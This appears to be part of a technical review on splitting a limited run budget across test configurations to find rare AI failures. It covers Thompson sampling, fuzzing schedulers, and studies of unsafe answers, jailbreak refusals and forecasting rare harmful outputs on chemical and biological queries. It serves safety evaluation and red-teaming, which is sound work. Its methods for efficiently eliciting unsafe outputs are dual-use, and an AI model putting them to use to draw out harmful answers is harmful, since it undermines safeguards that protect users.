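Under the distinct-failure objective, a configuration that has failed once is worth no more runs. If the evaluator plans n runs of it and stops at the first failure, the expected number of runs is

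[1 − (1 − p)^n] / p

In the running example, the best fixed split gave 88 runs to A, 285 to B and 627 to C. With early stopping, they use on average 20, 94 and 358 runs, a total of about 470 of the 1,000 planned. The expected number of failing configurations found is still 2.65.

The evaluator can spend the other 530 runs on configurations that haven't failed yet. If beliefs about the configurations are independent, the best policy is always to run the one of these that is most likely to fail on its next run. This is obvious when one run is left. When more are left, call the most likely configuration i, and suppose the evaluator runs another configuration, j, first. After that run, i is still the most likely to fail, because a pass makes a failure of j less likely and a failure removes j from the list. By the same reasoning for the remaining runs, the evaluator should run i next. Running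 j and then i leads to the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as running i and then j, so starting with i is at least as good.

If the rates are known, clean runs don't change them, and the policy is to run A until it fails, then B until it fails, then C, then D. If the evaluator has the same prior for every configuration, the policy is to cycle through all of them and drop each one when it fails. With 1,000 runs, the plans compare as follows:

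| Plan | What the evaluator must know | Expected failing configurations found |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, fixed in advance | Nothing | 2.36 |
| Best split, fixed in advance | The failure rates | 2.65 |
| Cycle, dropping each configuration when it fails | Nothing | 2.68 |
| Most failure-prone first, moving on at each failure | The order of the rates | 2.91 |

Cycling through the configurations and dropping each one once it fails finds slightly more failures than the best fixed split, even though it uses no knowledge of the failure rates. A and B usually fail early, so their remaining runs go to C and D.

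The last plan does better still, but it depends heavily on the order. If the evaluator puts C and D the wrong way round, the plan finds 2.25 failing configurations on average, because it gets stuck on D. If the whole order is reversed, the average falls to 0.46. Cycling is the better choice for an evaluator who isn't fairly sure of the order.

Both adaptive plans assume that each configuration has only one cause of failure. If A also has a second, rarer cause, an evaluator who drops A at its first failure will probably miss it. Having a person check that first failure also helps, because dropping a configuration over a false flag could leave a real failure undetected.

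### Going back to configurations that fail

Under the failure-count objective, the evaluator should instead return to a configuration that has failed, because it will probably fail again. Dividing runs under this objective is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns money now, but another machine may pay more.

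A greedy gambler always plays the machine with the highest estimated payout rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose the gambler has played two machines many times and knows that their payout rates are close to 60% and 40%. The estimate for a third machine is also 40%, but is based on only a few plays. The gambler never plays the third machine again, although it could easily be the best. Making some plays at random doesn't solve the problem, because the second machine gets as many of those plays as the third, even though it is almost certainly worse than the first.

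Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, chooses each machine with the probability that it is the best one. In this example, it would choose the first machine 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second practically never. For an evaluator with a Beta(a, b) prior for each configuration, the steps are:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each configuration's current distribution.
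2. Run the configuration with the highest draw.
3. If the run fails, add 1 to that configuration's a. If it passes, add 1 to its b.
4. Repeat until the budget is gone.

Suppose A, B, C and D all start with a = 1 and b = 99, which gives each an expected failure rate of 1%. The four draws are 0.4%, 1.7%, 0.9% and 0.2%, so the evaluator runs B. If the run passes, B's distribution becomes Beta(1, 100), and its expected failure rate falls to 1/101, or 0.99%. If the run fails, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 99), and the expected rate rises to 2/101, or 1.98%. The other three distributions stay the same.

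Suppose each configuration has had 100 runs, in which A failed five times, B once, and C and D not at all. A's next draw will be the highest about nine times in ten, so A soon gets most of the runs. This suits someone collecting examples of bad behaviour, but an evaluator looking for failures in C and D would do better with cycling and dropping.

Maji and Chowdhury use Thompson sampling to choose among their airline scenarios. They multiply each scenario's sampled failure rate by its severity score, so a scenario with an irreversible action can be chosen over one with a higher sampled rate. In a second version, they fit a statistical model after every run to predict failure from features such as whether the scenario involves a payment. They count its prediction as two extra runs of each scenario, so a failure in one payment scenario can raise the estimates for untested ones. They report that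 this helps mainly when the total number of runs is small.

#### How little a clean run teaches

Adaptive policies get much less information from results when failures are rare. Suppose the prior on a configuration's failure rate is Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%. One clean run lowers the expected rate to 0.0999%, and 250 clean runs lower it to 0.08%. A failure on the first run would instead raise it to about 0.2%.

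For clean configurations with priors of this form, there is an exact formula for how strongly Thompson sampling prefers one to another. If their current distributions are Beta(1, b₁) and Beta(1, b₂), the first has the higher draw with probability

b₂ / (b₁ + b₂)

The policy picks an untested configuration over one that has passed 250 times with probability 1,249/2,248, or 56%, so the choice is still nearly random. If four configurations each fail in 0.1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will produce no failures, and the policy will then have chosen almost at random.

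The prior matters a great deal here. Maji and Chowdhury start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the policy would choose the untested configuration 99.6% of the time. It would spread its runs almost evenly until something failed, but only because the prior's expected failure rate is 50%.

### Finding one faulty configuration among many

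In the cases so far, one real failure has been enough to show that a configuration is faulty. Sometimes one isn't enough, for example when nobody can review the judge's flags. Even harmless configurations will then be flagged now and then, so the evaluator has to find one that is flagged unusually often.

*Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) studies this problem with an unlimited supply of coins. A share α of the coins are heavy, meaning they land heads with probability p + ε, and the rest land heads with probability p − ε. The aim is to pick a coin that has at least a 1 − δ probability of being heavy, using as few tosses as possible on average. In an evaluation, each coin corresponds to a test configuration and each head to a flagged run.

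Each coin has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its results if it is heavy divided by their probability if it is not. Chandrasekaran and Karp prove that the best policy is always to toss the coin with the highest ratio. A new coin has a ratio of 1, and a single tail lowers it below 1. An evaluator following this policy therefore moves to a new configuration if the first run is clean. If the first run is flagged, the evaluator stays with that configuration until its ratio drops below 1.

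For small enough δ, the expected number of tosses is at most

(16/ε²) × [(1 − α)/α + ln((1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ))]

The first term in the brackets accounts for the runs needed to search, and it doubles when faulty configurations become half as common. The second accounts for the runs needed to become sure, and it grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

Suppose 1% of configurations are faulty, the judge flags 3% of their runs and 1% of all other runs, and the evaluator wants to be 95% sure. A flag triples the ratio and a clean run lowers it by 2%, so after a single flag, the evaluator gives up on a configuration once it has had 54 clean runs. The policy takes about 11,000 runs on average and uses about two on a typical configuration. It abandons 98% of the faulty configurations it tests, which is acceptable only because there are always more faulty configurations to find.

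The formula gives a limit of 17 million runs for the same example. This limit is far too high because the formula depends on 1/ε², which suits flag rates near 50%. If all the flag rates were ten times lower, the formula would give about a hundred times as many runs, but the policy would need only about ten times as many.

#### Fixed against adaptive sample sizes

How much of this efficiency comes from adapting? Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, compare adaptive policies with plans that toss every coin the same number of times, m. Write θ₁ and θ₀ for the heads rates of heavy and other coins. If the two rates are close together and m is small, a fixed plan needs a total number of tosses of at least the order of

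θ₀(1 − θ₀) ln(1/δ) / [α²(θ₁ − θ₀)²]

The best adaptive policies need about ln(1/δ)/[α(θ₁ − θ₀)²] runs, fewer by a factor of roughly 1/α. With the best choice of m, the proven gap shrinks to a factor of about ln(1/α). If 1% of configurations are faulty, these factors are 100 and 4.6, though both could change because the theory leaves some constants unspecified.

In the example with flag rates of 3% and 1%, the best fixed plan gives each configuration about 600 runs. It takes roughly 100,000 runs in total, about nine times as many as the adaptive policy, because it has to give every harmless configuration the full 600, while the adaptive policy drops most of them after one run.

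To choose m well, the evaluator must also know α and both rates, θ₀ and θ₁. Jamieson and colleagues show that without these values, the number of runs a fixed plan needs can grow with the square of 1/[α(θ₁ − θ₀)²]. They give an adaptive method that requires none of these values and needs only logarithmic factors more runs than the best possible policy.

*Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) finds a similar advantage when a searcher must identify which of M places contains a target. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the length of the search, and the exponent is M times as large for an adaptive search as for one that checks every place equally often.

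All these gains disappear if harmless configurations are never flagged. A single flag is then enough to identify a harmful configuration, and running each new configuration once finds one in 1/(αθ₁) runs on average. No adaptive policy can improve on that, for the same reason as under the any-failure objective. An evaluator who can check flags by hand therefore needs an adaptive policy much less than one who can't.

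#### Is there a bad configuration at all?

A release decision may depend on whether any configuration on a fixed list fails too often. Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019) study this question in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, with medical diagnosis and machine faults in mind. A configuration is bad if its failure rate is at least θ_U and acceptable if the rate is below a lower threshold, θ_L. The evaluator must answer "yes" or "no" with an error probability of at most δ, and can answer "yes" after finding one bad configuration but must rule out every configuration to answer "no".

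The minimum cost depends on how quickly runs can tell two failure rates apart, which the following quantity measures:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

If at least one configuration is bad and the worst has failure rate p₁, Tabata and colleagues prove that the expected number of runs is more than

(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / d(p₁, θ_L)

If all K configurations are acceptable, it is more than

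Σᵢ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / d(pᵢ, θ_U)

With 100 configurations, thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and an error probability of 5%, the first bound is 18 runs if one configuration fails in 5% of runs. If no configuration ever fails, the second bound is 264 runs per configuration, or about 26,400 in total. Changing the order of the runs can't lower that total, because every configuration has to be cleared separately.

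The 18 runs don't include those needed to find the bad configuration. If the other 99 never fail and the evaluator has no idea which one is bad, cycling through all 100 takes about 1,950 runs on average to produce the first failure. Even with these included, a "yes" takes far fewer runs than a "no".

Tabata and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the error limit. It keeps running a configuration while the observed failure rate is above a level between the two thresholds, and drops it once an upper confidence limit falls below θ_U. With the numbers above, it would drop a configuration with no failures only after about 81,500 runs, even though a configuration that fails in 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. The algorithm needs so many runs because its confidence limits have to work for any failure rate and don't account for how little results vary when failures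 are rare. The simulations that compared these limits with older ones used failure rates between 20% and 80%. An evaluator of rare failures could keep the algorithm's structure but should use exact binomial limits.

### Scheduling in fuzzing

Software testers have used adaptive allocation for years in fuzzing, where each run takes little compute and a crash is easy to detect. *Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing* (Woo, 2013) treats the choice of what to fuzz as a bandit problem. A configuration is a program and a valid input file, called a seed. In each run, the fuzzer flips a few random bits of the seed and records whether the program crashes and, if so, which bug caused it. The aim is to find as many different bugs as possible in a fixed time.

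Woo points out that ordinary bandit algorithms don't suit the search for new bugs, because each bug found leaves fewer to find, whereas a good slot machine stays good. The problem is closer to collecting coupons whose frequencies are unknown. No scheduler can be best for every possible set of frequencies, so each has to assume something about where new bugs are likely. One of Woo's assumptions, based on the rule of three, is that after n runs the next run has a 3/n chance of showing something new.

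Woo's team fuzzed 100 seeds for one video program and 100 file converters for ten days each, using 48,000 hours of processor time. They then replayed the logs to compare 26 schedulers. The one they recommend chooses configurations at random, favoring those that have produced more bugs per unit of time. On average, it found 1.5 times as many bugs as the scheduler in a leading fuzzing tool. That scheduler was already adaptive, based on bugs per run, so the result doesn't measure the gain over an even split. The recommended scheduler also keeps returning to programs that have crashed, whereas the policy for one cause per configuration would drop them. Returning to them makes sense if a program with one bug is likely to have more.

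Later fuzzers apply the same idea to other choices. *EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues) found that the fuzzer AFL wastes much of its effort on seeds that keep leading to common paths through a program. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg, 2018) used Thompson sampling to choose how to alter inputs, and found more crashes than standard AFL. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) used Thompson sampling to choose seeds, and did better than 11 other schedulers in tests that took 35 years of processor time.

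*Fuzzing at Scale* (Nikolić and Jain, 2024) gives the most direct comparison with an even split. It divided a few processors among thousands of programs, with a baseline that gave every program the same amount of time. Schedulers that favoured programs making progress did up to 30% better than this baseline, about as much as testers gain by switching from a weak fuzzer to a strong one. With the best scheduler, two three-day campaigns found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs.

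These schedulers measured progress by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the inputs have reached. Coverage rises long before anything crashes, so a scheduler can use runs that find no bugs to identify promising programs. An evaluator whose judge reports only pass or fail has no such signal, so until the first failure, changing the split can't improve on a fixed plan.

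## How have uneven splits compared with even ones in tests of language models?

Few tests of language models offer a signal like code coverage, so an evaluator who wants to improve on an even split usually has to rely on earlier passes and failures, the wording of the prompts, or a similar model's results. Five recent studies used one or more of these. Their aims differed, and none was designed to find failures as rare as C's or D's.

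### Collecting severe failures

Maji and Chowdhury compared several methods of choosing which scenario to run next when testing their airline booking agent. They had 824 recorded runs of 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 runs per scenario, in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. They shuffled these runs, and each time a method chose a scenario, they revealed its next recorded result instead of making a new run. They repeated this with 30 different shuffles.

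The objective was the total severity of the failed runs, repeats included. As a ceiling, they calculated the score of an "oracle" that picks the most severe failures out of the record. No real policy could reach this ceiling, because the oracle knows the result of every single run and not just the failure rates. The table shows the percentage of the oracle's score that each policy reached:

| Policy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
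|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × severity | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The second and third policies choose the scenario with the best record nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. They treat an untested scenario as if it always failed.

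With 50 runs, the best policy collected 215 severity points, compared with 62 for the even split. The published costs imply that the best policy found about 44 failed runs with an average severity of 4.9, while the even split found about 22 with an average of 2.9. Most of this gain didn't require Thompson sampling, since a simple rule that multiplied each scenario's observed failure rate by its severity reached 82% of the ceiling. Thompson sampling was clearly better than this rule at 300 and 500 runs, but not at 100. Scenario features helped Thompson sampling only at 50 and 100 runs. All of these comparisons reshuffle the same 824 runs, so the significance tests don't show how much the results would vary with other scenarios or another agent.

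The best policy scored 3.5 times as many points as the even split at 50 runs, 2.4 times as many at 300, and 1.2 times as many at 700. The gap narrowed partly because the test used recorded runs. At 700 runs, every policy had used 85% of the record, and the adaptive ones had almost no failures left to collect. In a live test, they could have kept running the same failing scenarios.

Maji and Chowdhury do not report how many different scenarios failed under each policy. The even split ran 50 scenarios once each, so its roughly 22 failures were all in different scenarios. The best policy probably found failures in fewer. Nearly all of its failures had severity 5, and the oracle's scores imply that the whole record contained at most 85 of those. About 87% of the policy's runs failed, so it must have concentrated on scenarios that fail almost every time. With about 12 recorded runs per scenario,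 85 failures are enough for only seven or eight such scenarios. Someone who wanted a list of scenarios to repair would probably have been better off with the even split.

The study also provides little evidence about rare failures. About 42% of the even split's runs failed, partly because GPT-4o is an old model. Another 24 scenarios never failed, but each had only a dozen recorded runs. A configuration like A would pass 12 runs in a row 54% of the time, and one like B 89% of the time, so either would probably have been counted among those 24. The even split gave the 24 scenarios 34% of its first 50 runs, while the best policy gave them less than 3%. This saved about a third of the budget if those scenarios never fail, but if some of them fail rarely, the policy mostly skipped the scenarios where it could have found new failures.

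### Ranking prompts that have passed so far

Broadwater and Broadwater, by contrast, started with prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five runs. These prompts all had the same record, so the researchers couldn't use past results to decide which ones should get more runs. They had to rank the prompts using their text instead.

They trained a model to predict unsafe answers from features such as a prompt's length and vocabulary, together with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The model learned from the five-run results of other prompts. It never saw the results of the later 150 runs, or any results for prompts with the same intent as the one it was scoring. They then checked how many of the clean prompts in the top tenth of the ranking failed in the 150 runs:

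| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five clean runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 new runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Clean prompts in the top tenth | 493 | 561 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 new runs | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Share of hidden failures in the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A random tenth of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures, so the ranking did 2.5 times as well as chance for Qwen and 1.9 times as well for Gemma. A much simpler rule, choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed, did almost as well, finding 24.1% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma. Choosing the longest prompts did better than chance for Gemma but worse for Qwen.

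The method was also tested on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. When Qwen had no safety instruction, the top tenth contained 3 of its 21 hidden failures, compared with about 2 expected by chance. These numbers are too small to show much.

Broadwater and Broadwater compared 150 runs on each of the top-ranked prompts with 150 runs on each of the same number of random prompts. They did not compare it with an even split, and this choice of baseline matters more than the ranking method. For Qwen, 150 runs on each of 493 prompts comes to 73,950 runs, enough to run every clean prompt 15 more times instead.

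A rough estimate from the published totals is that 15 more runs of every clean prompt would expose about 330 failing prompts for Qwen, compared with 201 for the ranked tenth. This assumes that Qwen's failure rates follow a Beta distribution that matches the number of prompts that failed within 5 runs (771) and within 150 (1,554). That distribution implies that 6.9% of all answers are unsafe, not far from the 7.5% observed. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 75 failing prompts, compared with 40 for the ranked tenth, although the distribution fits Gemma less well.

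The even split would therefore probably have beaten the ranking as the study used it. Many of the failing prompts in the top tenth would have shown a failure long before their 150th run, and the remaining runs could have been used to look for failures in other prompts. A ranking could still be useful if the evaluator spread the extra runs over more prompts, for example by giving the top half more runs than the bottom half, but the study didn't test this.

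In the running example, 150 runs would expose a failure in B 78% of the time, in C 26% and in D 3%. This study would therefore count most prompts like C and D as safe, so it can't show whether the ranking would find them.

### How good does prior knowledge have to be?

Bae tested the value of prior knowledge on a different task, dividing a language model's attempts among mathematics, programming and proof problems to solve as many as possible. The arithmetic is the same as for the distinct-failure objective, with solving a problem in place of finding a configuration's failure. A checker confirms correct answers, and the round-robin baseline cycles through the problems, dropping each one once the model has solved it.

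In one experiment, the small model Pythia-1.4B made an average of 16 attempts per problem on 128 mathematics problems. It succeeded in 1.3% of attempts overall, close to B's failure rate. The model solved 14.1% of the problems under round-robin, and no more under Thompson sampling with the same prior for every problem. It solved about 27% when Thompson sampling used a prior based on the results of a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, on the same problems. Two other adaptive policies gained about as much from that prior.

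Bae repeated the comparison on six sets of problems with three budgets each. No policy without information about individual problems beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points, as the theory predicts.

To find out how accurate the prior has to be, Bae added noise to the larger model's results. The measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between the prior and the true success rates, which is 1 if they put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Thompson sampling's gain for Pythia-1.4B fell steadily:

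| Rank correlation of the prior | Change in problems solved, compared with round-robin |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | +12.2 points |
| 0.83 | +8.5 points |
| 0.67 | +4.2 points |
| 0.50 | +1.9 points |
| 0.42 | +0.6 points |
| 0.29 | −0.8 points |
| 0.19 | −1.1 points |

In this experiment, the break-even point for Thompson sampling was between 0.3 and 0.4 on all three models. For the policy that always chooses the problem most likely to be solved next, it was about 0.55 on one of the models. In theory that policy is best, but only if its user's beliefs are correct.

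Low-compute substitutes for past results barely reached the break-even point on the weakest models. Bae asked strong language models to judge each problem's difficulty from its text. Their judgments had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates, and using them as a prior gained at most 1.7 points. Trying each problem 16 times with a smaller model first, and counting those attempts toward the budget, lost between 1.7 and 4.2 points.

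This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Broadwater and Broadwater. Their ranking also used the text of the prompts, but it learned from the tested model's own failures on thousands of other prompts, whereas the difficulty judgments came from models that had seen few or none of the weak model's results. Asking a language model to guess which scenarios will fail is more like using these difficulty judgments.

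#### When a good prior does harm

A prior with a high correlation doesn't guarantee an improvement over an even split. Bae also generated new answers from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solved 91% of the problems with round-robin and 16 attempts per problem. A prior from a larger model in the same family had a rank correlation of 0.77, but Thompson sampling with that prior solved 4.2 percentage points fewer problems than round-robin, and another adaptive policy solved 10.9 points fewer. The only room for improvement was on the few hard problems, and the prior kept attempts away from them.

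Evaluators can end up in the same position. Once they have found the common failures, the rest are in configurations with a low prior probability of failure, so small errors in those probabilities matter a lot. One remedy is to mix the informative prior with a prior that is the same for every configuration. When Bae put three-quarters of the weight on the informative prior, the losses disappeared and most of the gain on a harder set remained, but Bae chose that weight after seeing the results. A weight chosen in advance by cross-validation was also safer than the unmixed prior, but it lost nearly half of the gain on the harder set.

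A split based on the true success rates can still do worse than an even one. Bae tested fixed splits, with no checker to stop after a success, and gave every rule the true success rates. For Pythia-1.4B, the best split solved 8.4 points more than the even one, but a rule that gave the most attempts to the hardest third of the problems solved about 3 points fewer. Similarly, in the earlier example of A, B, C and D, giving more runs to rarer failures did much worse than an even split. Of 221 papers on dividing a model's computing effort, Bae counted at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. Such rules can work well when the budget is large enough to solve most of the problems.

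#### How far the comparison with failures holds

The formulas apply directly, but evaluators may lack the information they require. Bae could build priors from collections of recorded answers, the largest with 10,000 per problem. Evaluators usually have far less data. If the previous version of a model had been run 250 times on each configuration, one like D would have shown no failures 95% of the time, making its record indistinguishable from a harmless configuration's.

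The scenarios most likely to produce failures may also have changed since earlier tests. A mathematics problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for a similar one, but developers try to fix the failures they find, so a scenario that failed often last year may now rarely fail. The break-even figures are therefore more useful as a check than as a forecast. An evaluator can compare the prior's ranking of scenarios with the ranking from early results, and return to an even split if the two have little in common. When failures are rare, though, the early results may contain too few for that comparison.

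### What false flags do to the comparison

Most of these experiments used a perfect checker. Bae also simulated one that sometimes accepts wrong answers, which corresponds to a judge that flags clean runs. For Pythia-1.4B, Thompson sampling's gain over round-robin fell from 11.1 points with a perfect checker to 10.1 when the checker accepted 1% of wrong answers, 6.7 at 2% and 0.6 at 5%. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did not reduce the gain.

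False acceptances greatly reduce the gain from a better policy because they remove problems from the pool. Round-robin then stops wasting attempts on hopeless problems without needing a prior, which leaves little to improve. Bae shows that the loss depends mainly on the number of attempts per problem multiplied by the false-acceptance rate. For Pythia-1.4B, half of the largest possible gain was lost when this product reached about 0.25. If the same relation holds for an evaluator who gives each configuration 250 runs, a false-flag rate of 0.1% would halve the gain. This applies only if the evaluator drops flagged configurations without checking the flag.

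Real judges can be much worse than the simulated ones. Bae screened nine reward models, which are trained to score answers, on hard science questions. They were about as good as chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Bae then used two of them as checkers, and no policy solved more than about 1% of the questions. On hard mathematics problems, the best reward model preserved around half of the gain available with a perfect checker.

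False flags could also affect the counts of hidden failures. The judge that Broadwater and Broadwater used agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers, and one flag in 150 runs was enough to count a prompt as failing. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 3,900 safe answers, 3.8% of completely safe prompts would get at least one flag, which is the share reported for Gemma. The rate would have to be about one in 860 to produce Qwen's 16.0%. The sample is too small to rule out either rate.

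The top tenth of the ranking had more flagged prompts than the rest. Random false flags can't explain this difference, because they would be equally common in every part of the ranking. The ranking must therefore reflect a real property of the prompts, which could be a tendency to produce unsafe answers or to confuse the judge. The results can't show which, because the same judge labelled both the answers used for training and those used to check the ranking.

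### When the configurations look alike

An uneven split relies on differences between configurations. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a test set meet a standard, such as a refusal rate above 95%. The method keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt and gives the next run to the prompt expected to most reduce uncertainty about that count. As a result, prompts whose refusal rates are close to the standard get many more runs than those clearly above or below it.

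They compared this method with round-robin on four test sets. The table shows how many fewer runs it needed to reach the accuracy that round-robin had at the end of the full test:

| Test set | What the model does | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by searching the web | 40–67% |
| ALFWorld | Completes simulated household tasks | 20–53% |
| MT-Bench | Competes with another model for a judge's preference | 30–74%, but at two of seven standards it never held that accuracy |
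| JailbreakBench, standard of 80% or lower | Refuses harmful requests | 54–84% |
| JailbreakBench, standard of 95% | Refuses harmful requests | 0% |

The savings from uneven splits depend partly on how one measures accuracy. Kher and colleagues first compared each estimate with the one their statistical model would give after seeing every recorded run. With ten runs per prompt, the error of round-robin, which splits runs evenly, was then about three times as large as their method's on GAIA and ALFWorld. When they instead compared the estimates with a plain count of the prompts whose observed rate met the standard, round-robin's error was only 11% larger on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld.

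JailbreakBench with the 95% standard is the case most like a search for rare failures. The model tested, GPT-4o mini, refused 95 of the 100 harmful requests more than 95% of the time. Confirming a refusal rate above 95% takes many runs, and nearly every prompt needed them, so there was little reason to give one prompt more runs than another. With an 80% standard, a few refusals were enough to show that most prompts met it, and the remaining runs could go to the uncertain ones. In a simulation where every prompt failed one run in a million, the adaptive methods again had no advantage over round-robin.

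The adaptive method was also slow to try every prompt. With the 95% standard, it had tried 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts after 100 runs and needed 400 to try them all, while round-robin had tried them all after 100. At least one of the prompts almost always got a harmful answer. Round-robin would very probably find a failure like that in its first cycle, but the adaptive method might not try the prompt until much later.

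#### Screening first

A simpler way to adapt is to test everything briefly and then concentrate on whatever looks promising. Lee (2026) studied this in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, where the aim was to detect whether people prefer one language model's answers to another's overall. Each type of prompt first gets the same small number of human judgments, and the types with the largest apparent differences between the models then get all the rest. The baseline divides the judgments in proportion to how common each type is, which is an even split if the types are equally common.

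In simulations, screening was more likely than the proportional split to detect the difference when a few types of prompt accounted for most of it. When the difference was similar across all types, screening was less likely to detect it, because the second stage had no better types to concentrate on and the final test ignored the judgments from the first stage. An evaluator looking for failures would still benefit from the first stage, because a failure found during screening is as useful as any other.

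Lee also replayed recorded human judgments. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models on their own prompts, screening did not help on average and sometimes made detection less likely. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models. Most pairs showed no improvement, but the largest gain was 17.5 percentage points.

A theorem in the same paper shows that the proportional split has the best worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes an adversary who puts the whole difference into the type of prompt with the fewest judgments for its size, so the theorem is closer to the cautious plan for a failure in an unknown place than to a result about evenly spread differences. Lee takes the theorem to mean that no other split can do much better when the difference is spread across many types of prompt,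 but the simulations and replays are better evidence for that case.

Screening is much harder for rare failures than for human preferences, where both answers are common and even a few judgments give some information. Lee recommends a first stage of at least 10 ln m judgments for each of m types, which comes to 14 for four types and 46 for 100. With 14 runs of each configuration in the running example, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 51% for A, 13% for B, 3% for C and 0.3% for D. There is a 41% chance that none would fail, leaving the evaluator no basis for choosing where to concentrate the remaining runs. With 100 configurations, the first stage would need about 4,600 runs, more than four times the whole budget.

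### Where uneven splits won

The results depend on what each study counted as success:

| Study | What it tried to maximise or estimate | When an uneven split did better | When an even split did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and Chowdhury | Total severity of failures, repeats included | At every budget tested, most clearly at 50 runs | Probably for the number of different failing scenarios at 50 runs, which they did not report |
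| Broadwater and Broadwater | Failing prompts among those with five clean runs | Not tested; the ranking beat a random choice of prompts | Probably with the same number of runs spread over all clean prompts |
| Bae | Number of problems solved | On hard problems, with good past results from a similar model | With no informative prior, a weak prior, mostly easy problems or many false acceptances |
| Kher and colleagues | Accuracy of the number of prompts that meet a standard | When many prompts were clearly above or below the standard | When nearly all prompts needed many runs to confirm a strict standard |
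| Lee | Chance of detecting a preference between two models | When a few types of prompt accounted for most of the difference | When the difference was spread across types, or the budget was too small for screening |

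## What can be done when failures are too rare for any split to find?

Suppose no configuration fails more than once in a million runs. However 1,000 runs are split, the chance of seeing a failure is at most 0.1%, and raising it to 95% would take about three million runs. Failures this rare can still matter after release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

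The evaluator can record more than pass or fail for each run, or sample from a different distribution where failures are common and correct for the change afterward.

### Reading probabilities instead of outcomes

The chance that a language model writes exactly a given text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can calculate that a query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a certain answer without seeing the model produce it.

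Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and then forecast the highest value in a much larger set. The forecast uses extreme value theory, which says that the largest of many random draws follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

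ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, a Gumbel distribution makes the logarithm of this share nearly a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ u − vψ

Jones and colleagues fit u and v to the ten highest scores. One query in n scores above the point where S(ψ) is 1/n, which is

ψₙ = (ln n + u) / v

Converting back gives an elicitation probability of exp(−e^(−ψₙ)). Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and measures the first two rows of this table. The factor is then three-quarters, and the other rows follow:

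| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that about one of them exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 (forecast) |

Small errors in the early measurements grow quickly in the forecast. If the second measurement had been one in 320,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be one in 400.

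To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would give one fixed harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the measurements, was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were falsely reassuring 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

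A fixed answer is only a stand-in for the behaviour, because the model could give the same information in other words. So Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. But the sampling took at least a million runs, so this approach doesn't help someone who has 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping queries that are clearly not among the most dangerous.

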